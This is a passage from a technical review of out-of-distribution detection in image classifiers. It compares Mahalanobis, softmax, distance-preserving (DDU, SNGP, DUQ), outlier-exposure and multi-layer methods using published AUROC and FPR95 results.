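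However, a nonlinear score such as the Mahalanobis score can outperform a linear oracle. In the earlier two-feature example, point C lies halfway between the 3s and the 5s along the first feature. If every unfamiliar image resembled C and differed from the digits only along that feature, any linear score that ranked the unfamiliar images above the 3s would rank them below the 5s, so its AUROC would be about 50%. The Mahalanobis score would detect nearly all of the unfamiliar images. Some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may therefore come from using a straight boundary.

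Their other main result is that the features retain useful information that goes unused. Choosing directions with knowledge of the unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. They found the main directions of the familiar and unfamiliar features together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Most of the avoidable error in those networks came from directions that added noise to the distance, which an ordinary detector can't identify.

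Garrepalli's earlier study split each dataset into known and new classes. It used a more flexible oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and also included networks whose training had included the new classes. The table shows the AUROC for each step, using the better of two versions of the oracle.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new classes | CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 new classes |
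|---|---|---|
| Largest logit, the best usable score | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle on the same features | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Oracle on features trained with the new classes | 98.7% | 82.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the oracle gained 12.9 points without any change to the features, and better features added another 8.2. The original features had therefore kept much of the information that distinguishes the new classes, even though training hadn't required it. On CIFAR-100, training on the new classes added only 1.9 points. Most of the remaining error there persisted after this training, so it can't be due to the network not having been trained on those classes.

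These figures are the best empirical reply to Li and colleagues, but they do not provide a usable detector, because Garrepalli trained the oracle on the same new classes that it later had to detect. Another experiment shows how much this training matters. Garrepalli added a loss that required the CIFAR-10 features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. The oracle's AUROC rose from 90.5% to 98.3%, while that of the largest logit, which did not use the extra information, rose only from 77.6% to 78.7%.

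### Does "no easy fix" follow?

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers for OOD detection is misguided, "with no easy fix". The dog experiment shows only that some classifiers lose the relevant information. The stronger argument is that even when the information survives, nobody can know in advance which part of it to use.

This difficulty extends beyond classifiers. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. For example, any detector's OOD scores can be used to rank the MNIST digits. Suppose the unfamiliar inputs come from people with very neat handwriting, whose digits all resemble the half with the lowest scores. These inputs come from a different distribution, but the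 detector's AUROC is 25%, below the 50% expected by chance. No detector could determine from one neat 3 which group of people wrote it, and few users would want that digit rejected.

The question that Li and colleagues consider the right one therefore has no answer until someone specifies the alternatives. They make a related point with an example in one dimension. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. The table compares two scores on this example and on its mirror image:

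| OOD score | AUROC, unfamiliar values around 2 | AUROC, unfamiliar values around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 92% | 8% |
| Distance from 0 | 86% | 86% |

Li and colleagues take the example to show that a good model of the familiar data need not give the best detector. It also shows that distance is a useful compromise, because it works in both cases even when we don't know which side the unfamiliar values will be on, though it is never the best score here.

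The claim that there is "no easy fix" is thus justified if a fix must work for every possible unfamiliar input, but the experiments don't rule out better detection of the kinds of input a user expects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining on many classes generally helps, although the largest network they tested still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC with the linear oracle.

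### Missing features and new ones

Feature collapse explains how a detector can miss an unfamiliar input. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain how detectors succeed. It holds that a detector based on the largest logit responds mostly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

In a hypothetical example, a digit network might have three features for the digit 3: an upper curve, a lower curve and an opening on the left. Each feature adds 2 to the logit for 3 when present, and the detector rejects images whose largest logit is below 4.

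| Image | Familiar features present | Largest logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3 | All three | 6 | Accept |
| Letter J | Lower curve | 2 | Reject, correctly |
| 3 with its lower half covered | Upper curve | 2 | Reject, wrongly |
| 3 with a J beside it | All three | 6 | Accept, missing the J |

The detector rejects the J because two features are missing. The J's long vertical stroke has no effect on the score. If the hypothesis is right, covering part of a known object should cause false alarms, and a new object next to a known one should go unnoticed. An attacker can also construct an input whose internal features look familiar.

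Garrepalli's results fit the hypothesis. On the CIFAR-10 features, the largest logit had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 59.3% for a score based on how easily random splits isolate an image and 44.3% for one that compares an image's local density with that of its neighbours. Those two scores use all the features, whereas each logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its class. But distance-based scores sometimes do much better than logits, so the hypothesis can't describe every detector. In the tests by Pearce and colleagues, for example, density did much better than logits for the MNIST network.

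Some of the evidence for this explanation is weak. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that a network trained on MNIST had more difficulty with Omniglot's handwritten characters than with noise, and attributes this to the familiar features the characters share with digits. But a detector that responded to new features would probably also detect noise more easily, since noise has more of them. The pattern also didn't hold in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, where softmax confidence detected Omniglot characters better than Gaussian noise.

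A later explanation attributes part of the problem to the output layer. A logit is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight, and a weight close to zero nearly removes its feature from the sum. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues call this attenuation in *COSTARR* (2025). A feature with a near-zero weight for one class may be important for another, so the network still computes it. An unfamiliar image can activate such features in unusual ways while barely changing the logit of its predicted class.

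Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class, comparing 40 of its images with the unfamiliar photographs that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones. The researchers then scored each image from 0 to 1 by comparing its features, both before and after multiplication by the weights, with the class averages and scaling the result by the logit. The familiar images averaged 0.65 and the unfamiliar ones 0.37.

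Averages for one chosen class don't show how much the two groups overlap, but Rabinowitz and colleagues also report significant improvements across five ImageNet networks. A network trained to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes is likely to learn many features beyond those it uses for any one class, much more so than the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

Neither approach helps when the hidden layers don't represent something in the input. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) therefore looks for parts of the input that the familiar features don't explain, and reports that counting them as evidence of an anomaly reduces the number of missed anomalies.

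### Networks trained on one kind of image

If every training image is a microscope image of tissue, knowing that an input is a microscope image does not help a network tell the classes apart. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network trained on such single-domain data discards this information and so can fail to reject even a handwritten digit.

Their proof divides an input x into class features and domain features, which are independent of each other, and assumes that training finds a representation z that minimises

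L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here y is the class, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises all the information the representation keeps, and the second rewards information that helps predict the class. Domain features increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best representation contains no information about them.

Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't include the first term, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. The theorem also describes only what the features reveal about training images, because mutual information is averaged over the distribution of those images. It doesn't determine where other images land. In the example with holes and legs, no training image has legs, so the features of both networks contain zero information about legs. Yet Network 2 still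 puts the letter A in an empty part of the latent space.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each of 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite photographs, food and playing cards. They write in the abstract that models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST. In their detailed results for colon tissue, however, 53% is the average FPR95 for softmax confidence over eight unfamiliar datasets, and the figure for MNIST alone is 38%. The Mahalanobis score on the same network averaged 12.5%, so the features still contained much of the information that softmax confidence missed.

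Some of the ability to detect images from other domains may come from ImageNet pretraining. Averaged over ten of the datasets, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 16% on these images with the pretrained network and 35% with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, although the ResNet-50 also used a different loss. New classes from the same domain were harder to detect with both networks, at about 60% and 62% respectively.

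*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a 2026 paper from the same group, gives a more moderate account, in which training pushes the domain information into directions where familiar features vary little instead of erasing it completely. The paper measures the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of directions that share most of their variance. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. Even in those six, unfamiliar images had larger components outside the main directions than familiar images did in 28 of 30 comparisons.

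The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, kept many more directions because images within each class vary so much. The paper treats them as controls. If a low effective rank were the main cause of missed inputs, detection should be easier for these two. The table sets the 2026 ranks beside the 2025 detection results, for ResNet-50 networks in both papers:

| Training data | Effective rank per class | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
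|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue | About 1 | 77% | 4% |
| Colon tissue | About 1 | 53% | 13% |
| Satellite photographs | About 1 | 50% | 14% |
| Food | About 1 | 64% | 52% |
| Rubbish | 13 | 42% | 14% |
| Rocks | 62 | 72% | 44% |

A low effective rank alone doesn't seem to explain which networks fail. The rock network had by far the most directions, but it was among the worst at rejecting images from other domains. The comparison is rough, because the papers trained their networks separately and varied training images also force a detector to use a looser threshold.

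### Simple images and small directions

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* attributes a similar failure to neural collapse. As the clusters tighten, almost all the variance ends up in the directions that separate the classes. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training images only in the remaining directions, where the difference is too small to change an ordinary distance much. As a result, detectors recognise complicated unfamiliar photographs but miss simple images such as MNIST digits, which the paper calls a "simplicity paradox".

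The proposed score divides the latent space into these two sets of directions. It measures the distance to the nearest neighbours in each, rescales both distances by their usual spread among familiar images, and adds them with chosen weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 on MNIST from 31.3% to 2.3%. The network's features therefore still separated the digits from the photographs, but in directions that had almost no effect on the ordinary nearest-neighbour score.

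The paradox is doubtful, because other scores separated MNIST well on the same network. Softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 2.8%, and the energy score had 0.01%. Even the ordinary nearest-neighbour score averaged 36.8% over all seven sets, so it did no worse on MNIST than on most of the others. The Mahalanobis score did fail on MNIST, with an AUROC of 43% and essentially all the digits accepted. But low-variance directions are a poor explanation, because Mahalanobis distance normally gives them more weight. Short feature vectors could be the cause, as they were for the single-colour images that Müller and Hein tested.

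### When a new class looks more normal than the known ones

If unfamiliar features lie in the middle of the familiar ones, a detector can do worse than chance. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by holding out each class of a ten-class dataset in turn. They fitted three standard scores to the other nine classes without using labels, and counted how often the AUROC fell below 50%. They also measured "leakage", the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. If ten equally common classes were mixed at random, leakage would be about 90%.

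| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Share of AUROCs below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 24% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder | 84% | 50% |

The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images without class labels. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the two photograph datasets, the held-out class got lower out-of-distribution (OOD) scores than the known classes in nearly half the tests. Reversing the score would correct those cases but make the rest wrong, and a user would not know in advance whether a new class would score lower or higher than the known ones.

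Leakage distinguishes the clothing images from the photographs, but it does not predict AUROC precisely. For Fashion-MNIST, leakage was almost the same in both representations, while the share of AUROCs below 50% rose from 3% to 23%. Leakage is averaged over all classes, so it can hide one class that overlaps heavily with the rest.

Ascárate and colleagues did not test classifier features, so these failures cannot have happened because a classifier discarded information. Some classes already overlap in the pixels, at least when measured with ordinary distances. Training a classifier separates the known classes, which would lower their leakage, but a held-out class can still land inside one of them, as the dogs landed among the cats.

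## Can training keep unfamiliar inputs out of the clusters?

Ordinary training does little to make a classifier keep features that don't separate its known classes. Some researchers have tried to change this by tying the distances between features to the distances between images, training on examples that the network should reject, or making the network imitate another one trained on more kinds of image. Others leave the training unchanged and look for the missing information in earlier layers.

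### Preserving the distances between images

Feature collapse could not happen if images that differ always had features that differ. A two-sided Lipschitz condition requires this and sets limits on it:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′

Here f(x) is the feature vector of image x, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that the lower limit keeps the network sensitive to differences between images, and the upper limit stops small differences from changing the features too much. With K_L = 0.5, a letter at least 6 away from every training digit in pixel distance would have features at least 3 away from theirs.

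A method from 2020 called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) uses a gradient penalty to discourage the network from mapping unfamiliar inputs into the clusters. The penalty measures how strongly the features respond to small changes in the pixels and raises the loss if the response is too weak or too strong. DUQ also replaces the softmax layer with one centre per class and uses the distance to the nearest centre as its OOD score. The penalty adds a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate a gradient a second time. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) reports that DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100, where the centres were too noisy because each class had so few images.

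Spectral normalisation takes less computation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the method divides the matrix by this number. A matrix that triples one coordinate and halves another has a norm of 3, so after the division it multiplies them by 1 and 1/6. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, says this step prevents feature collapse. By itself, though, it only limits stretching. A layer that keeps one coordinate and erases the other already has a spectral norm of 1, so the division leaves it unchanged.

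The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, and α is below 1, the block can cancel at most a share α of any difference. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives the resulting limits, which for L blocks are

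(1 − α)ᴸ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴸ ‖x − x′‖

In the earlier example with holes and legs, a 0 and a capital A differ by 1, and only in their legs. To erase that difference, g would have to subtract all of it, which requires an α of 1. With α = 0.5, one block must leave at least half of the difference. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten such blocks could shrink the difference to 0.001 while stretching others 58-fold.

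SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), another method from 2020, combines this normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer, whose predictions become less certain as features get further from the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, counts it among the strongest single-network methods, requiring little more computation than an ordinary prediction. However, SNGP normalises only the convolutions. The batch normalisation layers between them can stretch distances again, so van Amersfoort and colleagues extended the limit to those layers.

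### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were necessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer, then scores inputs by their density under one Gaussian per class. Standard residual connections that halve the resolution keep only one pixel from each two-by-two patch, so DDU averages all four to preserve more of the image.

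They tested it on Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits, with Fashion-MNIST clothing as the unfamiliar data:

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Softmax entropy did about equally well on all three networks, but the density score depended heavily on the network. In LeNet and VGG-16, many images of clothing had the same density as digits, while in the ResNet almost none did. The ResNet therefore kept information that the other two lost. The test doesn't show whether the normalisation was responsible, because the ResNet also has residual connections, which LeNet and VGG-16 lack, and Mukhoti and colleagues did not include a ResNet without the normalisation.

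Their CIFAR-10 experiments do include one. The table gives average AUROCs over 25 runs, all with the same large residual network:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Density, no spectral normalisation | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Density, spectral normalisation (DDU) | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
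| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Entropy of five networks' averaged output | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU matched the performance of five networks while using only one, which is its main practical attraction. On the house numbers, it beat softmax entropy by 3.4 points, about half of which came from spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-100, the harder test, it gained 2 points, with only 0.4 from normalisation and the rest from using density instead of entropy.

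Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation. When they added spectral normalisation to a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the density score's AUROC changed by less than half a point on all three datasets. The benefit also varied by dataset. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation raised the AUROC from 78% to 83% on Tiny ImageNet but left it at 87.5% on house numbers.

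### Is pixel distance the right thing to preserve?

The theory behind these methods does not apply to the networks that use them. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no function that reduces the number of dimensions can satisfy the two-sided condition. The digit network turns 784 pixel values into 256 features, so for any image there are at least 528 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels leaves the features almost unchanged.

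Smith and colleagues turn this into a method for finding collapsed pairs. The method takes n small steps of length ε, each in a direction that currently has no effect on the features, chosen so that the steps don't cancel out. The image moves a distance of up to nε, but the features move only in proportion to nε². For a total distance of 10, a hundred steps of 0.1 give an nε² of 1, and a thousand steps of 0.01 give 0.1. With enough steps, the starting and final images are far apart but have nearly identical features.

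A second gap is that the limits require α to be below 1, but most researchers get better results with a looser constraint. Mukhoti and colleagues set their constraint to 3 for Dirty-MNIST, where the lower limit no longer guarantees anything.

The method could still work on real images despite these two gaps, because the recipe may produce pairs unlike anything a user would submit. Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for its success. When a convolutional network reduces an image's resolution, it loses fine detail but can keep broad shapes. They prove that normalised residual blocks preserve the distances between blurred versions of two images if the images differ mainly in their broad shapes. The proof needs this condition to hold at every intermediate layer too, which they don't think can be shown without further assumptions.

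Pixel distances are a poor guide to meaning, even if a network preserves them. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white bar 2 pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving it 2 pixels to the right changes 80 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √80, or 8.9. Adding a 12-pixel crossbar to the original 1 turns it into a letter t, at a distance of only √12, or 3.5. The condition would therefore guarantee more separation between the two 1s than between the original 1 and the t.

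Postels and colleagues suspect that this is why stronger constraints didn't reliably help in their experiments. They trained networks on MNIST with constraints of different strengths and tested them on rotated digits, measuring how well each uncertainty score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse rankings (a correlation of −0.83). They also found no strong positive relationship between constraint strength and OOD detection for any method that constrains distances.

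Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the two-sided constraint in two related methods. It improved detection for the easier datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or for microscope images of tissue. Like Mukhoti and colleagues, they attribute most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied DDU to recordings of brain activity and found no significant difference between normalising one convolutional layer and normalising them all.

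Besides preserving distances, spectral normalisation might help by reducing overfitting, as any limit on the weights can. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tries to separate these two effects by measuring each network's accuracy and how well it preserves distances. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, normalisation raised the correlation between uncertainty and actual risk by about 0.1. Either effect could explain this gain.

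*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) goes further in its criticism, arguing that tight Lipschitz limits make feature collapse worse because they concentrate a network's outputs around their mean. But the theorem it relies on is about the absolute spread of those outputs. Dividing all features by ten would concentrate them in the same way and leave every Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so the argument doesn't show that familiar and unfamiliar inputs become harder to separate.

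The constraint also made networks less accurate when Charpentier and colleagues trained them on ordinary MNIST and tested them on coloured digits. Keeping colour in a network's features can help detect that a digit has an unusual colour, but the colour can then also cause the network to misclassify the digit. Density scores have a related weakness, since low density indicates that an image is unusual, but the network may still classify it correctly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, Postels and colleagues found that DDU's density distinguished correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 67%, compared with 78% for softmax entropy and 83% for SNGP.

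### Training on examples to reject

A more direct remedy is to show the network some inputs that belong to none of its classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained digit networks on MNIST together with handwritten letters from NIST, a larger collection of handwriting. They did not add an eleventh class for the letters. Their Entropic Open-Set loss instead asks the network to be equally unsure about all the digits:

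- for a digit of class c, the loss is −log p_c, the usual cross-entropy
- for a letter, the loss is −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K), where K is the number of classes

With ten classes, the second expression reaches its minimum of 2.3 when the network assigns each digit a probability of 10%. The J that the invented digit network labelled a 3 with 93% confidence would have a loss of 5.2.

If the output layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes all the logits equal and so minimises the loss for a letter. But any vector at right angles to all the class weights does the same, however long it is, and a small change in its direction can then make the network confident again. Dhamija and colleagues therefore add a second term, which gives the Objectosphere loss:

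- for a digit, add λ × max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)²
- for a letter, add λ × ‖z‖²

The constant ξ is the minimum length for a digit's features, and λ sets the weight of the new term. With ξ = 50, a digit whose features have length 40 adds 100λ to the loss, and one with length 60 adds nothing. A letter whose features have length 3 adds 9λ. The loss for a letter now has a single minimum, at the origin. Centre loss acts only on the features of known classes, whereas this loss also acts on those of unfamiliar inputs.

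Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with only two features in its last hidden layer, so they could plot its latent space without t-SNE. They tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. After ordinary training, many of these characters landed among the digits. When letters were added to training as an eleventh class, most of the characters fell in that class's region, but many still overlapped with digits, some of them far from the origin, where confidence is high. With the Objectosphere loss, the digits formed long lobes pointing away from the origin and the Devanagari characters gathered near it. The average feature length was 77 for digits and 2 for unfamiliar images, compared with 95 and 32 after ordinary training.

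The table shows how many digits each network both accepted and classified correctly, with the threshold set so that it accepted 1% of the unfamiliar images:

| Training | Devanagari | notMNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 7.8% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Letters as an eleventh class | 75.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 95.8% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

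The notMNIST result is less impressive than it looks because the network had already trained on handwritten letters, so only the typeface was new. Devanagari is the better test because its characters were absent from training, and the improvement was even larger there. Still, a two-dimensional latent space has little room for ten classes and everything else, which may be why ordinary training did so badly.

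A ResNet-18 with 1,024 features gained much less. Dhamija and colleagues trained it to classify CIFAR-10 and to reject half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100, then tested it on the other half. At the same 1% threshold, the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted and correctly classified rose from 23% with ordinary training to 36% with the Objectosphere loss. Multiplying softmax confidence by feature length raised it to 43%, but they don't report how an ordinary network performs with that score.

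This approach is widely known as outlier exposure, after a 2018 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. Its main difficulty is that the unfamiliar inputs a network receives in use may not resemble the ones used in training. When the ResNet-18 was tested on house numbers instead of CIFAR-100 categories, the Entropic Open-Set loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 43% against 46%. The Objectosphere loss reached 51%, but this gain over ordinary training was less than half its gain on CIFAR-100.

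Training the digit network to reject letters also protected it against photographs, but training it to reject photographs did not protect it against letters. Photographs differ so much from digits that a network can probably reject them by texture alone, without learning how digits differ in shape from other symbols. The best examples to train on are therefore the ones most like the known classes. They are also the hardest to collect, because some may look the same as a known class, as a capital I can look like a 1.

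Some later work changes where the rejected examples should go. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy et al., 2026) describes one method that pushes the features of rejected examples into directions at right angles to the class weights, the same directions that the Objectosphere loss empties. Either arrangement could suit a detector designed for it, but both still require guessing what kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive.

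### Reading earlier layers

A network may compute a feature in one layer and drop it in a later one. In the example with holes and legs, a middle layer could respond to the legs of an A even if the last layer responds only to holes. A detector that reads both layers would then catch the A without any change to the training. Lee and colleagues already combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers in 2018, but with weights that they tuned on unfamiliar images. Prototype Fusion, the method of Gul and colleagues, needs no such tuning:

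1. Run some labelled training images through the finished network and record the output of its last three stages.
2. In each stage, average every channel over the whole image and divide the resulting vector by its length.
3. Average these vectors within each class to get one prototype per class and stage, and scale it to length 1.
4. For a new image, find the cosine with the closest prototype in each stage, and average the three cosines.
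5. Use one minus this average as the OOD score.

As an invented example, suppose an ordinary 0 has cosines of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 in the three stages, and an A has 0.80, 0.85 and 0.98. Their last-stage cosines are equal and so can't distinguish them, but their scores are 0.03 for the 0 and 0.12 for the A.

In a comparison on three sets of familiar images, including ImageNet, Gul and colleagues got better average results from the last three stages than from the last one alone. Between 5% and 10% of the training images were enough to build good prototypes. But the averages hide a sharp difference between kinds of unfamiliar image. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

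| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.9% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 74.5% |

House numbers look different from CIFAR photographs, and earlier layers distinguish the two very well. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs of different things, and the earlier layers did not help tell them apart. With another architecture, DenseNet-100, the method did 8 points worse than softmax confidence at separating these two datasets. The published average for that network trained on CIFAR-100, 88.9%, must be a mistake, because the two results behind it, 67.6% and 96.3%, average 82.0%.

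The pattern recalls the first-layer averages of Yang and colleagues, which detected notMNIST almost perfectly from its printed look. Prototype Fusion also averages each channel over the whole image, so it discards the location of each response. Such a detector would suit a user who wants to reject any image from an unusual source, but it could easily worsen the decisions of a digit reader that should accept house numbers and reject letters.

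### Borrowing features from a broader network

For networks trained on a single kind of image, *Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes a teacher that has seen many kinds. The teacher is DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from a wide range of images without labels, and its weights stay fixed. Teacher-guided training works as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's features u(x) for each training image, their overall mean μ, and the mean of each class.
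2. Subtract μ, then remove the directions in which the class means differ. What remains, r(x), describes how images vary apart from their class, for example in style or in the way the camera or microscope recorded them.
3. Attach a small extra module to the student network and train it to predict r(x) from the student's own features z.
4. After training, discard the teacher and the extra module.

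The loss is

cross-entropy + λ × average of [1 − cos(module's prediction, r(x))]

If the student's features contained only the class, the module could not predict r(x), so the second term trains the student to keep more information than the class. The method requires no unfamiliar images, and the trained student runs as fast as before.

The authors trained ResNet-50 students on eight datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as tissue, food or yoga poses, and withheld about a third of the classes. The extra term increased the effective rank of the features in 39 of 40 training runs. For colon tissue it rose from 5 to 12, and for yoga poses from 4.5 to 47. The table shows the average results for the Mahalanobis score. Its figures follow the convention in Dietterich's slides, so they give the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar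 ones:

| Network | Other kinds of image | New classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Supervised contrastive training pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It did worse than ordinary training in both columns, which is evidence against tighter classes as a remedy here. With a nearest-neighbour score, however, it did better on new classes of the same kind (65%, against 70% for ordinary training). Teacher-guided training nearly halved the false alarms for other kinds of image. Its accuracy rose on average and fell noticeably only for yoga poses, by 4.1 points.

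The benefit depends on how much the teacher can add to what the student has already learned. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the false alarm rate for other kinds of image fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The gain also varies between scores, and softmax confidence got worse on some datasets, including Fashion-MNIST. A user who can run a second network might do better to use the teacher directly for this part of the task, since it made far fewer false alarms than any of the students.

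New classes of the same kind were harder to detect. The teacher alone did worse on them than an ordinary ResNet-50, because its features don't concentrate on the differences between tissue types. The student improved by 11 points, perhaps because some of the variation it kept within each class also helps to distinguish new ones. But to catch 95% of images from new classes, the detector had to reject 59% of the familiar images, and the paper describes this problem as largely unsolved.

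## Do distance-based scores keep their advantage on larger and pretrained networks?

On small networks, distance-based scores beat softmax confidence by a wide margin for MNIST but by very little for CIFAR-100. This advantage could shrink further on larger networks, because they usually have more classes to tell apart, or it could grow again, because many of them were first trained on far more images than the final task provides. *OpenOOD v1.5* extended its benchmark to ImageNet and to broadly pretrained networks such as DINOv2. Later studies use its near-OOD and far-OOD photographs to compare scores across many networks.

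### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet classifiers on two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets. More than half of the classifiers were pretrained on a larger dataset. The table gives the average FPR95. The far-OOD column is calculated from their averages over all five datasets and over the two near-OOD ones.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.6% | 44% |
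| Energy | 64.0% | 46% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.5% | 35% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis++ (features divided by their length) | 52.9% | 23% |

On far-OOD images, every distance-based score beats softmax confidence by at least 9 points. On near-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour score does worse than softmax confidence, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score does only 3 points better. Mahalanobis++ keeps a clear lead in both columns, but it still accepts more than half of the near-OOD images.

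The averages hide large differences between networks. For the SwinV2 classifier discussed earlier, the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepted 70% of near-OOD images, while softmax confidence accepted 56%. For a vision transformer trained with augreg, a tuned mix of augmentation and regularisation, the Mahalanobis score accepted only 45% and softmax confidence 64%. Dividing the features by their length lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 47% for SwinV2 but raised it slightly, to 49%, for the augreg network, whose features already had similar lengths.

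### How a vector of zeros can look familiar

Müller and Hein tested the effect of feature length directly by multiplying the SwinV2 features of unfamiliar images by a constant and leaving those of familiar images unchanged. The Mahalanobis score detected every unfamiliar image when the features were doubled, and none when they were halved or multiplied by zero.

That last result is surprising because the detector in the earlier two-feature example rejected point C, which lay at the origin, between the two classes. In the version with 254 extra features, where the threshold was 294, the detector can accept a point at the origin. If the extra features average zero, they add about 254 to an ordinary image's squared distance but nothing to that of a vector of zeros, which stays at 16. Weak activations put an image close to the average in hundreds of directions, and this outweighs its unusual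 position between the classes.

Feature length also affects which familiar images the detector rejects. At the usual threshold, it wrongly rejects 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, or 2,500. On SwinV2, these false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the ordinary Mahalanobis score, and from 728 with Mahalanobis++, which divides each feature vector by its length. If all classes were equally likely to cause false alarms, they would come from about 918 classes. The shared covariance therefore fits the classes better after the division, but still unevenly.

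### A signal outside the class weights

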